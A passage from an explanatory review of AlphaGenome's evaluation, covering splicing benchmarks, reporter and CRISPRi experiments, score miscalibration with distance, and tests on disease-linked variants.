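- **Splice junctions** between the exon and its neighbours disappear, and a new junction joins the neighbours directly.
- **RNA-seq coverage** drops strongly over the exon.

On its own, the fall in splice site usage could also reflect a shift to another site nearby, but the new junction points to exon skipping. The loss of coverage is consistent with skipping, though it isn't independent confirmation. The predictions also agree with the RNA that GTEx measured.

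A G-to-C variant in *COL6A2*, a collagen gene on chromosome 21, disrupts the donor at the end of an exon and creates a new one. The cell therefore keeps the exon but extends it to the new donor. For the aorta, AlphaGenome predicts the new junction and the longer exon, and both appear in the GTEx data.

The GTEx sample for *COL6A2* comes from a person with one normal copy of the gene, so roughly half of the RNA should still have the normal exon. AlphaGenome's ALT prediction covers only the changed copy, so the two can be compared for the kind of change but not for its size.

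Avsec and colleagues chose both variants as illustrations, so these cases show how detailed a correct prediction can be, but not how often the model is correct. They also applied in silico mutagenesis to the junction predictions around exon 9 of another gene, *U2SURP*, and found known splicing motifs.

### Accuracy on unseen DNA

Avsec and colleagues also tested the splicing outputs more broadly, on held-out DNA. The model had to find the donors and acceptors among all the bases of the test sequences and predict how often each tissue uses them. For junctions, it had to distinguish donor–acceptor pairs that occur in RNA-seq data from those that do not, then predict the number of fragments for each pair that occurs. The researchers report accurate predictions of sites and usage, and high correlations for junction counts, PSI5 and PSI3.

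The correlation for junction counts is the easiest of these to misread. As with correlations for gene expression, a model can score well by predicting which genes are more active, even if it divides each gene's RNA wrongly among the junctions. PSI5 and PSI3 remove this advantage, so they test splicing more strictly.

A model can achieve a good correlation for PSI by correctly predicting the many splice sites that cells use almost always or almost never, even if it does worse on the rest. Avsec and colleagues say that AlphaGenome still needs to improve on intermediate cases, such as an exon that appears in 40% of a gene's RNA, and on differences between tissues. These problems are related because an exon near 40% in one tissue may well be at 70% in another, whereas an exon included in all of the gene's RNA in every tissue does not vary. The DNA is the same in each tissue, so the model has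 to learn from the training tracks how each tissue's splicing proteins respond to it.

AlphaGenome sometimes predicts tissue-specific splicing correctly. But a researcher should trust a predicted loss of a strong splice site more than a predicted shift from 40% to 30% in one tissue.

### Variants that change splicing in GTEx donors

Avsec and colleagues ran seven tests of whether a score can pick out variants that affect splicing. Their main score, a composite of AlphaGenome's three splicing outputs, came first in six, ahead of methods including SpliceAI, Pangolin and DeltaSplice.

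Two of the tests use sQTLs from 49 GTEx tissues. The full dataset, which the Borzoi team assembled, pairs 21,514 causal cases with as many non-causal ones at similar distances from a splice site, so random guessing gives an auPRC of 0.5. Each case is one variant in one tissue. One test covers variants within 200 bp of a splice site, and the other extends to 10 kb. Variants within 200 bp can damage the site itself or a motif beside it, while those several kilobases away have to act less directly, for instance by creating a new site. AlphaGenome performed best on both tests.

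sQTLs reflect splicing in human tissue, with every gene in its natural place. But they share the limits of other QTLs, and variants that destroy an important gene's splicing are usually too rare to appear among them.

The third test covers rare variants. Some GTEx donors have splicing outliers, which are junctions that differ sharply from those of other donors. Avsec and colleagues looked for variants within 250 bp of an outlier junction in the same person, keeping only those that had a frequency below 0.1% and were carried by at most two donors. Of more than a million rare variants, 5,819 were linked to an outlier in at least one tissue.

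AlphaGenome ranked these variants best without any training on the task. Avsec and colleagues also trained a classifier on AlphaGenome's scores, and it outperformed AbSplice, an existing classifier that they retrained on the same data. Their classifier also used measured RNA to tell whether a tissue uses the splice site, so its result does not depend on DNA alone.

The outlier test resembles rare-disease diagnosis more closely than the sQTL tests do, but its labels are less certain. When only one or two people carry a variant, the variant may lie near an unusual junction by chance, and the real cause may be another variant or a problem with the sample.

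### Clinical labels and an artificial gene

Three more tests use ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories and clinics record whether variants cause disease. Avsec and colleagues counted variants labelled pathogenic or likely pathogenic as positives, and those labelled benign or likely benign as negatives. They tested three classes separately:

- **Deep intronic and synonymous variants** lie more than 6 bp into an intron, or more than 3 bp into an exon without changing the protein's amino acids.
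- **Splice region variants** lie closer to a splice site than that.
- **Missense variants** change an amino acid. The researchers kept only those that AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind model, predicts to be harmless to the protein, so that any harm is more likely to come from splicing.

The seventh test uses MFASS, an experiment that Chong and colleagues published in 2019. They put 2,339 human exons into minigenes (small artificial genes) and measured how 27,733 single-letter variants changed the share of RNA that included the exon. A variant counts as splice-disrupting if it changed that share by at least 0.5.

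| Test | Positives | Negatives | Random guessing | Best other model | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, deep intronic and synonymous | 1,628 | 95,269 | 0.02 | 0.64 (Pangolin) | 0.66 |
| ClinVar, splice region | 7,155 | 47,354 | 0.13 | 0.55 (Pangolin) | 0.57 |
| ClinVar, missense | 5,108 | 100,031 | 0.05 | 0.16 (Pangolin, DeltaSplice) | 0.18 |
| MFASS | 1,040 | 26,464 | 0.04 | 0.54 (Pangolin) | 0.51 |

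All the scores are auPRCs. SpliceAI and DeltaSplice both reached 0.49 on MFASS, so AlphaGenome came second there.

AlphaGenome leads by only 0.02 in every ClinVar class, and because the scores are rounded, the real gap could be between 0.01 and 0.03. The relative improvement is about 3% for deep intronic and synonymous variants, 5% for the splice region and 18% for missense variants, where both models perform poorly. Pangolin's lead on MFASS is slightly larger than AlphaGenome's lead in any ClinVar class.

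A clinical label records whether a variant causes disease, and disrupting splicing is only one way it can do so. Some of the 5,108 pathogenic missense variants probably damage the protein in a way that AlphaMissense missed. Even a perfect model of splicing would rank those low, which may be partly why no model scores above 0.18. A variant may also change splicing without causing disease.

ClinVar labels are also not fully independent of the models. Laboratories can use computer predictions as supporting evidence when they classify a variant, and SpliceAI has been available since 2019. If a high SpliceAI score helped get a variant labelled pathogenic, testing against that label favours SpliceAI and any model that makes similar predictions.

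Another problem arises when a test mixes different kinds of variant. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found that recent models look better than they are because pathogenic variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. In the counts above, 13% of splice-region variants are pathogenic, compared with 2% of deep intronic and synonymous ones. If the two classes were combined, a score based only on a variant's class, ignoring the changed letter, would reach an auROC of 0.74.

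Avsec and colleagues avoided most of this inflation by testing the classes separately, but some remains within each class. In the splice region, for example, a change to the GT at the start of an intron is far more likely to cause disease than a change five bases further in.

MFASS gives the most direct evidence of cause and effect, because the two versions of a minigene differ only in the variant. But a minigene contains only a short piece of the original gene, so it leaves out distant sequence and most of the neighbouring splice sites that would normally compete with the exon. MFASS also measures only whether the RNA includes the exon. AlphaGenome's long input and junction predictions help little with this task, which may be why a model with a much shorter input can outperform it.

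Newer experiments avoid the artificial setting by editing the genome itself. *cPRIME enables endogenous mapping of genetic variant effects at RNA level* (2026) describes one such experiment, which measures RNA from genes in their natural place. Its developers have so far compared the results with predictions from SpliceAI and Pangolin, but not from AlphaGenome.

### What the junction score adds

Avsec and colleagues also tested the junction score without the other two parts of the composite. It beat the earlier models on five of the seven tests. The exceptions were MFASS and the deep intronic and synonymous class of ClinVar. This is good evidence that predicting junctions helps detect variants that disrupt splicing.

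All seven tests have yes-or-no answers. A model gets full credit for scoring the *DLG1* deletion highly, whether it predicts exon skipping or a shift to another splice site. The evidence that AlphaGenome predicts the right new junction comes from individual examples, such as *DLG1* and *COL6A2*, and from its accuracy on normal junctions in unseen DNA. The identity of the new junction matters more than the score to someone designing a treatment that blocks a faulty splice site, but nobody has yet reported how often the model predicts it correctly across a large set of variants.

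### An independent test on patients' variants

*Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* (Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues, November 2026) is the most informative outside comparison. It covers people with inherited retinal dystrophies, a group of diseases that cause blindness. In 30% to 40% of cases, sequencing the exons does not reveal the cause. Some of these patients have a variant deep inside an intron that makes the cell treat part of the intron as an exon.

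The researchers collected 36 pathogenic variants, all more than 50 bp from the nearest exon. Experiments had confirmed ten of them, and the other 26 had pathogenic or likely pathogenic labels in ClinVar. For comparison, they used 103 benign intronic variants, each with a frequency above 1%. They scored the variants with AlphaGenome, using the same composite score as Avsec and colleagues but an input of about 524 kb, half the maximum.

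| Model | What it predicts | auROC (95% interval) | auPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Splicing | 0.917 (0.843–0.977) | 0.880 |
| Pangolin | Splicing | 0.916 (0.843–0.982) | 0.891 |
| AlphaGenome | All readouts, scored on splicing | 0.902 (0.813–0.970) | 0.881 |
| OpenSpliceAI | Splicing | 0.842 (0.761–0.915) | 0.763 |
| CADD | General harmfulness | 0.657 (0.533–0.767) | 0.542 |
| GPN-Star | Evolutionary constraint | 0.554 (0.444–0.659) | 0.326 |

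AlphaGenome is third by auROC and second by auPRC, but the test can't separate the top three models. It has only 36 positives, so the models' intervals overlap almost completely. The margins in ClinVar are also narrow, which fits with AlphaGenome being about as good as SpliceAI and Pangolin at finding harmful variants deep in introns. The auPRCs are much higher than those in Avsec and colleagues' test, mainly because 26% of the variants in this test are pathogenic, compared with 2% in theirs.

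The benign variants tended to lie closer to splice sites than the pathogenic ones (median distance 304 bp versus 1,103 bp). Shitik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 108 other benign variants at matching distances, and the results hardly changed. All the benign variants are common, however, so the test doesn't show how well a harmful variant would stand out among the thousands of other rare variants in a real patient.

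The results depend largely on the score threshold. Many researchers treat a SpliceAI or Pangolin score above 0.2 as a sign that a variant affects splicing. *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants* (2026), for instance, uses 0.2 for both models in a study of influenza infection. Among the retinal variants, a SpliceAI threshold of 0.2 identified only 24 of the 35 pathogenic variants that SpliceAI could score, while a threshold of 0.05 identified 28. But when Shitik and colleagues applied both thresholds to rare variants in 214 eye disease genes from 50 genomes, the lower threshold raised the average number of candidates to check per person from 8 to 85.

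These thresholds don't apply to AlphaGenome, because its composite score is the sum of three parts and can exceed 2. Shitik and colleagues used cut-offs of 2.0 for AlphaGenome and 0.05 for the other two to look for new candidates. Of the patients' variants with neither experimental confirmation nor a ClinVar entry, 26 passed all three cut-offs. Experiments have not yet shown how many of these alter splicing.

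Three of the ten experimentally confirmed variants had SpliceAI scores of 0.01 or less, so SpliceAI would have missed them at any practical threshold. Shitik and colleagues suggest that such variants act other than by creating a splice site. They might, for example, weaken an enhancer inside an intron. AlphaGenome's accessibility and expression scores might detect that effect, but the comparison used only the splicing scores.

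## Tests against laboratory changes to DNA

An experimenter can check whether a variant weakens an enhancer by changing that one letter and measuring the enhancer's activity again. This gives stronger evidence of cause than a population association because the two versions of the DNA differ only at the changed letter. In a population, nearby variants inherited together can show the same association.

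Two variants near the immune gene *HLA-C*, rs112466811 and rs115031819, lie three DNA letters apart and are equally common. They also have identical associations with the expression of six genes in GTEx lung tissue, so those data can't separate their effects. Weykopf, Bickmore and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, tested each change on its own. The first reduced the activity of the surrounding DNA by 46% and the second by 55%.

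### What a reporter assay leaves out

Those two figures come from a reporter assay. The experimenter puts a short piece of DNA and a reporter gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and introduces the plasmid into cells. The more reporter RNA the cells make, the more active the piece is. The large-scale form, the MPRA, tests thousands of pieces at once. MFASS, the minigene experiment among the splicing tests, applies a similar idea to exons.

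A plasmid lacks much of what determines a gene's expression in a chromosome. An enhancer that normally lies 100 kb from its gene sits within or beside the reporter, next to a promoter that may not be its own. The DNA has also lost its normal chromatin, so a sequence that the cell keeps tightly packed may become active on the plasmid. A reporter assay can therefore show that a letter affects what a piece of DNA can do, but not that it changes the expression of a particular gene in the body.

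The results can also depend on how the experimenter builds the plasmid. An earlier study found that the two versions of rs71327024 differed in activity in lung cancer cells. Weykopf and colleagues used the same cells and found the piece of DNA active, but saw no difference between its versions. They suggest that the results may differ because of the promoter, the position of the piece or its length.

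### Changing every letter of a promoter or enhancer

Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on reporter data from CAGI5, the fifth round of a community challenge in interpreting genomes. The data come from saturation mutagenesis, in which experimenters make nearly every possible single-letter change in a promoter or enhancer and measure the effect of each.

AlphaGenome has no output for reporter assays, so Avsec and colleagues used its predicted change in DNase-seq signal in a matching cell type as a substitute. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured effects for each promoter or enhancer. The average was 0.57, about the same as for ChromBPNet and an ensemble of Borzoi models. A regression that combines several readouts raised it to 0.65.

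AlphaGenome's lack of a lead here makes sense because the tested pieces are short, so its million-letter input gives it little advantage over ChromBPNet. A correlation of 0.57 corresponds to about a third of the variation in effects within a piece, which is enough to help choose letters for an experiment but not to replace the experiment. Each correlation covers only one promoter or enhancer, so the average cannot show whether the same score corresponds to the same effect in two different ones.

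### Variants linked to severe COVID-19

In an independent test, Weykopf and colleagues made a 170-letter piece of DNA for each version of 4,894 variants from genetic studies of severe COVID-19. They measured the pieces' activity in A549 cells, a lung cancer line, using STARR-seq (self-transcribing active regulatory region sequencing). In this form of MPRA, the tested piece is part of the reporter gene, so an active piece produces more RNA copies of itself.

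Only 166 variants lay in a piece of DNA that was active in at least one version. Of these, 29 changed the activity significantly. The alternative version lowered it in 22 cases and raised it in seven.

The researchers scored all 166 variants with AlphaGenome's A549 tracks and kept only predictions with an absolute quantile score above 0.99. At least one readout passed this threshold for 18 of the 29 variants that changed activity (62%), but also for 64 of the 137 that did not (47%). An extreme score on at least one readout was therefore a poor guide to which variants changed activity, so the researchers examined each readout separately.

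| Readout | Predictions past the threshold | Correlation with the measured change (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (RNA-seq) | 155 | −0.17 |
| Transcription factor binding | 70 | 0.23 |
| Histone modifications | 17 | Positive |
| Chromatin accessibility (DNase-seq) | 5 | Positive |
| Chromatin accessibility (ATAC-seq) | 4 | Positive |
| Transcription initiation (CAGE) | 5 | Positive |

A correlation based on four or five predictions means little by itself. The direction of the effects is more informative. The readouts in the last four rows flagged nine of the 29 variants, and the predicted direction was right for all nine. Random guessing would be right for all nine about once in 512 attempts. The nine include both gains and losses, so the model could not have achieved this by always predicting the more common direction.

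AlphaGenome missed the other 20 on these readouts. Its auROC was between 0.68 and 0.75, compared with 0.52 for RNA-seq. Malinois, a model trained specifically to predict reporter activity, did about as well, at 0.73. Weykopf and colleagues think both models struggled because most of the active pieces were weak enhancers and the variants had small effects.

The plasmid may also explain some of the misses. Only six of the 29 variants lie in DNA that is accessible or carries an active histone mark in ordinary A549 cells. The other 23 could have little effect in the chromosome, as AlphaGenome predicts, even though they change the reporter's activity.

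The RNA-seq predictions did poorly for a similar reason. AlphaGenome's expression score estimates the change in expression of real genes at their actual distance from the variant, whereas the reporter measures the activity of the piece of DNA itself. The median raw score among the RNA-seq predictions was −0.0069, a fall of only about 0.7%, although all of them had passed the quantile threshold.

Several kinds of evidence agree on one variant, rs6517156, in an intron of *IFNAR2*. Its alternative version cut reporter activity to a quarter, the largest loss among the 29. AlphaGenome predicts that this version makes the local chromatin less accessible and reduces the active marks H3K27ac and H3K4me1, and in silico mutagenesis suggests that it breaks a binding motif for the transcription factor p53. GTEx links the same version to lower *IFNAR2* expression in lung, and earlier studies had linked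 low expression to severe COVID-19. Confirming the mechanism would still require editing the variant in the chromosome.

Weykopf and colleagues also tested neighbouring variants together. Of 16 pairs in active DNA, nine had roughly the combined effect expected from their separate effects. Others did not, including rs77819001 and rs76667867, which lie six letters apart. The piece of DNA containing them stayed active when either letter changed but lost most of its activity when both did. Neither AlphaGenome nor Malinois identified a motif that could explain such cases. There are too few examples to judge how well either model predicts the effects of combined variants.

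### Silencing enhancers in their natural place

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) avoids the problems of the plasmid by silencing an enhancer in the chromosome. Experimenters target the enhancer with a CRISPR protein that cannot cut DNA but carries a repressor. If a gene's expression then falls, the enhancer was helping to activate that gene. CRISPRi silences a whole stretch of DNA without changing its letters, so it tests links between enhancers and genes, not the effects of single-letter variants.

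Avsec and colleagues used CRISPRi results collected for ENCODE-rE2G, a family of models that predict which enhancers act on which genes. They tested how well models could distinguish validated enhancer-gene pairs from other candidates. Most validated enhancers lie close to their genes, so distance alone helps identify them. The researchers therefore also compared the models within separate distance ranges.

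Without any training on this task, AlphaGenome outperformed Borzoi, particularly for enhancers more than 10 kb from the gene's start. Its auPRC was within 1% of the extended ENCODE-rE2G model's, which had trained on the task and on data from the same cell line. AlphaGenome scored well above a simpler ENCODE-rE2G model based on DNase-seq, and above predictions based on distance alone. When Avsec and colleagues gave the extended model an extra feature, based on how strongly AlphaGenome's prediction responds to changes in the enhancer's sequence, the combined model performed best at every distance.

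This is some of the best evidence that AlphaGenome has learned real long-range regulation, because the experiments interfered with enhancers in their natural place in the genome. But Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGenome and Borzoi still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers.

A model can rank enhancers well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. Suppose silencing one enhancer lowers a gene's expression by 30% and silencing another has no effect. A model that predicts falls of 3% and 0.5% ranks them correctly but underestimates the first effect tenfold.

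This problem was worse in Enformer. In 2023, researchers imitated CRISPRi experiments by scrambling enhancer sequences in Enformer's input. In cells, silencing a typical validated enhancer had reduced expression by about 20%, but Enformer predicted a fall of only about 4%. Although Enformer takes a long input, about two-thirds of its power to explain differences in expression came from the 1,001 letters around a gene's start.

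The researchers suggested that the cause was an imbalance in the training data. Sequences that look like enhancers are about as common 80 kb from a gene as 10 kb away, but far fewer of the distant ones affect that gene. A model that can't identify those few will make smaller errors overall if it gives all the distant sequences little weight. A longer input doesn't solve this, because it adds many more irrelevant candidates along with a few real enhancers.

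AlphaGenome's results beyond 10 kb are an improvement, but the evidence is still limited. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists rigorous evaluation against experiments on distant regulatory DNA among the model's outstanding problems.

### How scores shrink with distance

A July 2026 preprint, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, examines how the size of AlphaGenome's scores changes with distance. Its author, who is not affiliated with Google DeepMind, scored 20,549 single-letter variants in promoters and enhancers at 15 places (loci) in the genome and compared the scores with effects measured in saturation-mutagenesis reporter assays.

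For each locus, the researcher compared the spread of the predicted effects on gene expression with the spread of the measured effects. Spread is how far a typical variant's effect lies from the median for its locus. If predictions and measurements were on the same scale everywhere, the ratio of the two spreads would be the same at every locus. The table shows eight of the 15 loci, with the correlation between predicted and measured effects at each.

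| Target gene | Distance to the gene's start | Predicted spread | Measured spread | Ratio | Correlation within the locus (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 bp | 0.687 | 0.119 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *LDLR* | 79 bp | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *F9* | 126 bp | 0.419 | 0.133 | 3.14 | 0.37 |
| *RET* | 9,710 bp | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 bp | 0.002 | 0.059 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
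| *BCL11A* | 58,414 bp | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 bp | 0.008 | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 bp | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio of predicted to measured variation is 2.26 within 500 bp of a gene's start and 0.10 at 10 kb and beyond, so the predictions vary more than the measurements near the start and less far from it. Across all 15 loci, the Spearman correlation between distance and this ratio is −0.80.

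The researcher measured the same decline in another way, using 4,800 control variants around 12 genes and no laboratory data. From the promoter to 100 kb away, the spread of the RNA-seq scores fell about 25-fold, while the spread of the accessibility scores fell only about 2-fold. The preprint attributes this difference to the longer chain of steps between a distant variant and a gene's expression. The scoring method also contributes, because only the expression score depends on an effect reaching the gene.

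These data only partly support the preprint's conclusion that the scores shrink faster than real effects. A reporter assay puts a distant enhancer beside a promoter. The *SORT1* enhancer normally lies 123 kb from its gene, so a change in it could well affect the reporter more than it affects *SORT1* in a cell. Even a perfect model of the chromosome would predict smaller effects than the plasmid shows. The preprint mentions this limitation but should give it more weight. The CRISPRi tests are better evidence that the scores shrink too much, because they targeted enhancers in their natural place.

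Distance isn't the whole explanation either. The promoters of *LDLR* and *F9* both lie within 130 bp of the gene's start, but their ratios differ more than fivefold. The 2023 work on Enformer also found a mismatch between these two loci. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.64 and 0.3 within the individual loci, but at only 0.1 when the researchers pooled them. None of the 15 loci is between 328 bp and 9,710 bp from the gene's start, so the data can't separate the effect of distance from a general difference between promoters and enhancers.

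The preprint's method may exaggerate the spread near promoters. For each variant, the researcher took the most extreme score from about 400 RNA-seq tracks, whatever the cell type, instead of choosing a track that matched the assay. That could inflate the scores, but it would not explain why they are nearly zero at distant enhancers.

### Why one cut-off fails

Whatever the cause, the shrinkage is a problem for anyone who looks for important variants by applying one cut-off to raw expression scores across the genome. A cut-off of 0.1, for example, is small compared with the predicted spread of 0.687 at the *HBB* promoter, but more than 12 times the predicted spread of 0.008 at the *SORT1* enhancer. It would select many *HBB* variants and almost none at *SORT1*, although the reporter assay found about twice as much variation at *SORT1*.

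When the researcher pooled all 20,549 variants and ranked them by the size of their raw scores, the auROC for identifying those with a significant measured effect was only about 0.56. Using quantile scores would not improve this, because within a single track they keep the same order as the raw scores. Google DeepMind does not recommend a cut-off, and one of its team members told users that the right calibration might differ between classes of variant and between readouts.

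The preprint proposes dividing each score by the usual spread of scores at its locus. In the example above, this turns a score of 0.1 into 0.15 at *HBB* and 12.5 at *SORT1*. The correction raised the pooled auROC from 0.56 to 0.59, but it might not help at all, because the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.08 to +0.14.

Dividing the scores by the local spread will probably help only a little. It treats all loci as equally variable, but the measured spread differs almost sixfold between them, so the division also removes real differences. It also can't change the order of variants within a locus, so it doesn't make the scores informative at *TCF7L2*, where predicted and measured effects correlate at just 0.02.

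For now, expression scores are safest for comparing variants in the same promoter or enhancer. Accessibility scores may be better for comparisons across the genome because they shrink much less with distance. In the 2023 tests, Enformer's accessibility predictions had a more consistent scale between loci than its expression predictions. The preprint did not test AlphaGenome's accessibility scores against the reporter data, so their advantage across the genome remains a reasonable guess.

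AlphaGenome's ranking of variants is imperfect even within one promoter. The C228T mutation in the *TERT* promoter is a common driver of cancer, and in glioblastoma cells it had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in that promoter. AlphaGenome correctly predicted the direction of the effect but ranked the mutation 14th. A researcher who tested the top 2% of AlphaGenome's list would still have found it, though the preprint describes the lower rank as a serious demotion.

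Publications often give this variant's position in an older version of the reference genome, 115 bp away from its position in the current one. When the researcher entered the old position, the API returned a score without any warning, even though the reference letter didn't match. Users need to check the reference letter themselves before they trust a score.

### Editing the *RHD* gene

A few groups have tested AlphaGenome's predictions by editing the DNA of cells. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied *RHD*, the gene behind the Rh-positive blood type. They used AlphaGenome's RNA-seq track for K562, a leukaemia cell line that expresses *RHD*, to score single-letter changes and deletions in and around the gene. They chose two sites 12 letters apart near the gene's start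 and changed them in K562 cells with a base editor, which converts one letter to another without cutting both strands of the DNA.

AlphaGenome had predicted a large drop in expression for one edit and a modest drop for the other. The first edit clearly reduced both the gene's RNA and the amount of RhD protein on the cell surface. The second had a weaker effect, so the order of the effects matched the prediction. The experiment has the advantage of following an edit in the chromosome through to the protein.

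But two sites are very few, and a random guess would get their order right half the time. Both lie near the gene's start, where the models perform best, and the researchers had predicted a reduction for both, so the experiment doesn't show how often AlphaGenome predicts an effect that doesn't occur. The first edit also changed some neighbouring letters, so the drop in RNA may not come from the intended change alone. Liu and colleagues describe the second edit's effect inconsistently, reporting a marked reduction in RNA in one passage and no meaningful change in another.

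### Removing a motif or removing the protein

In *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome*, Liang, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2026) compared simulated deletions with a different change made in the laboratory. They found 11 possible motifs for the transcription factor C/EBPβ near the gene *TSC22D3*, deleted each in turn from AlphaGenome's input, and recorded the change in predicted H3K27ac in MM.1S, a myeloma cell line. To judge which changes were unusual, they also made 3,000 random deletions of the same length for each motif.

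Deleting either of two motifs lowered the predicted H3K27ac, by 18% in the stronger case. Deleting a third raised it, and the other eight deletions had no clear effect. The laboratory data came from another myeloma line, RPMI 8226, for which AlphaGenome has no tracks. Experimenters had disabled *CEBPB*, the gene for C/EBPβ, in these cells. They measured H3K27ac in untreated cells and in cells treated with dexamethasone, a drug that strongly activates *TSC22D3*.

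| Cells | Motifs with a measurable signal | Prediction agrees | Opposite direction | Effect in only one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Treated with dexamethasone | 11 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

This weakly supports the model, but the comparison is also a poor test of it. C/EBPβ can still bind everywhere else after one motif is deleted, whereas disabling its gene removes the protein from the whole cell. In the treated cells, H3K27ac fell at all 11 motifs, which may reflect the loss of activation across the region. AlphaGenome was also trained on untreated ENCODE cells, so it cannot account for the drug.

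Liang and colleagues argue that the mismatches should not count as false positives. They suggest, for example, that the motif with the reversed direction attracts HDAC1, an enzyme that removes marks such as H3K27ac. Chance is a simpler possibility. The prediction for that motif barely passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.046), and with 11 independent tests, at least one would pass by luck about 43% of the time. Deleting the individual motifs from the cells' own DNA would show which explanation is right.

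The Sanger Institute's test on more than half a million experiments would be far larger, but no published paper describes it. The only source is Ben Lehner's statement to the Science Media Centre, in which he does not say what the experiments changed or measured.

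## Variants linked to disease and traits

Laboratory tests can show that a DNA change alters gene regulation, but medical geneticists also need to know whether that effect contributes to disease. Avsec and colleagues began with a leukaemia mutation whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out.

### A leukaemia mutation near *TAL1*

T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (T-ALL) is a cancer of immature white blood cells. In some patients, the cancer cells switch on *TAL1*, a gene that promotes the disease. One mutation that causes this lies 7.5 kb from *TAL1* and replaces the letter C at position 47,239,296 of chromosome 1 with ACG. In 2014, Mansour and colleagues reported in *Science* that mutations at this site create a motif for the transcription factor MYB, and with it a new enhancer.

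Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions for the normal and mutated sequences. The table lists the predictions in the order in which a cell would probably carry out the corresponding steps, although the model makes all the predictions at once.

| Step | Prediction for the mutated sequence | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New MYB motif | Raises accessibility, H3K27ac and *TAL1* expression | Experimenters had found the motif |
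| Chromatin at the mutation | More accessible | Fits the known new enhancer |
| Active marks at the mutation | More H3K27ac and H3K4me1 | Fits the known new enhancer |
| Repressive marks near the gene's start | Less H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 | None cited |
| Mark of transcription along the gene | More H3K36me3 | None cited |
| *TAL1* RNA | More | Experimenters had found the increase |

The predictions for the repressive marks and H3K36me3 are consistent with the predicted rise in RNA, but that rise comes from the same model.

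In silico mutagenesis found no change within 40 bp of the insertion site that affects the predicted expression of *TAL1* in the normal sequence. In the mutated sequence, the prediction is affected by changes to the MYB motif and to a nearby motif that resembles those of the ETS family of transcription factors. This second motif is also in the normal DNA, but it affects the prediction only when the insertion is present. An ETS protein may help MYB activate the enhancer, but the motif's role is not yet known. Experimenters could investigate it by disrupting the motif in cells that carry the insertion.

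AlphaGenome has no tracks for the cell in which T-ALL begins. Avsec and colleagues used the closest match available, CD34+ common myeloid progenitors, which are early blood-forming cells that normally develop into blood cells other than T cells. These progenitors had no contact map, so the researchers averaged the contact scores across all the tissues that had one. The average can't show whether the new enhancer touches the *TAL1* promoter in blood cells. Even a map from the right cells would give little detail, because the 7.5 kb between the enhancer and the promoter is less than four of the model's 2,048 bp bins.

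### Comparing the mutation with shuffled ones

Avsec and colleagues collected the known *TAL1* mutations from several studies. These fall into three groups: insertions before the gene's start, a single-letter change in an intron, and mutations that create an enhancer past the gene's end. Because almost any insertion might change the predictions a little, they made control insertions of the same length with shuffled letters for each one. For the intronic change, the controls were the two other possible letters at that position.

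AlphaGenome predicted a larger rise in *TAL1* expression for the cancer mutations than for the controls. The cancer mutations also showed a distinct pattern when the researchers grouped all the variants by their predicted effects on every readout. The difference in predicted expression was largest in tracks from the thymus, where T cells mature, and from early blood-forming cells, so the choice of stand-in cell probably didn't cause the result.

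These controls are strong because they are in the same place as the real mutations, so a model that had learned only that DNA near *TAL1* is important would score both groups alike. But the test was easy in another way, because the researchers already knew which gene to look at, in which cells, and in which direction its expression should change. Someone searching a tumour's DNA for an unknown cause would have to compare thousands of mutations near many genes, and the *TAL1* analysis doesn't show how many false leads that search would produce.

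### Disease and trait variants against matched controls

Avsec and colleagues next used a larger collection of non-coding variants, which Benegas, Eraslan and Song had assembled to compare DNA models. The collection covers Mendelian diseases, which result mainly from changes in a single gene, and complex traits, such as height, which depend on many variants and on the environment.

| Kind of trait | Probable causal variants | Matched controls |
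|---|---|---|
| Mendelian | 338 | 3,042 |
| Complex | 1,140 | 10,260 |

Each causal variant had nine controls. The researchers counted how many variants in each group had a quantile score above a threshold in at least one track. As they raised the threshold, the causal variants stood out more strongly from the controls, but the model missed more of them. Recall was low, especially for complex traits.

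Strong enrichment and low recall can occur together, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20% of the Mendelian variants and 2% of their controls pass. The enrichment is tenfold, but only 68 causal variants pass and the other 270 do not. Because 61 controls also pass, nearly half of the selected variants are controls. In a patient's genome, harmless variants outnumber causal ones by far more than the nine to one in this example, so the share of harmless variants among those selected would be higher.

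Low recall for complex traits is unsurprising because each variant usually has a small effect, and a small change in a gene's expression may be enough to produce that effect. Many of these variants are also common, and the quantile score measures how far a variant stands out from common variants.

Accepting an extreme score in any track also weakens the filter. In an independent example, Lim (2026), in *GIA*, scored 15 variants linked to sites of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA itself, that researchers use to estimate a person's age. All 15 had an RNA-seq quantile score of at least 0.95 in some blood track. The median of their highest scores was 0.995, the same as for 15 matched variants linked to other methylation sites. Both groups were already associated with methylation, so the model would not necessarily separate them, but a score that nearly every variant reaches can't help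 to rank them. Lim instead used the raw chromatin scores, which ranged from 0.02 to 1.64.

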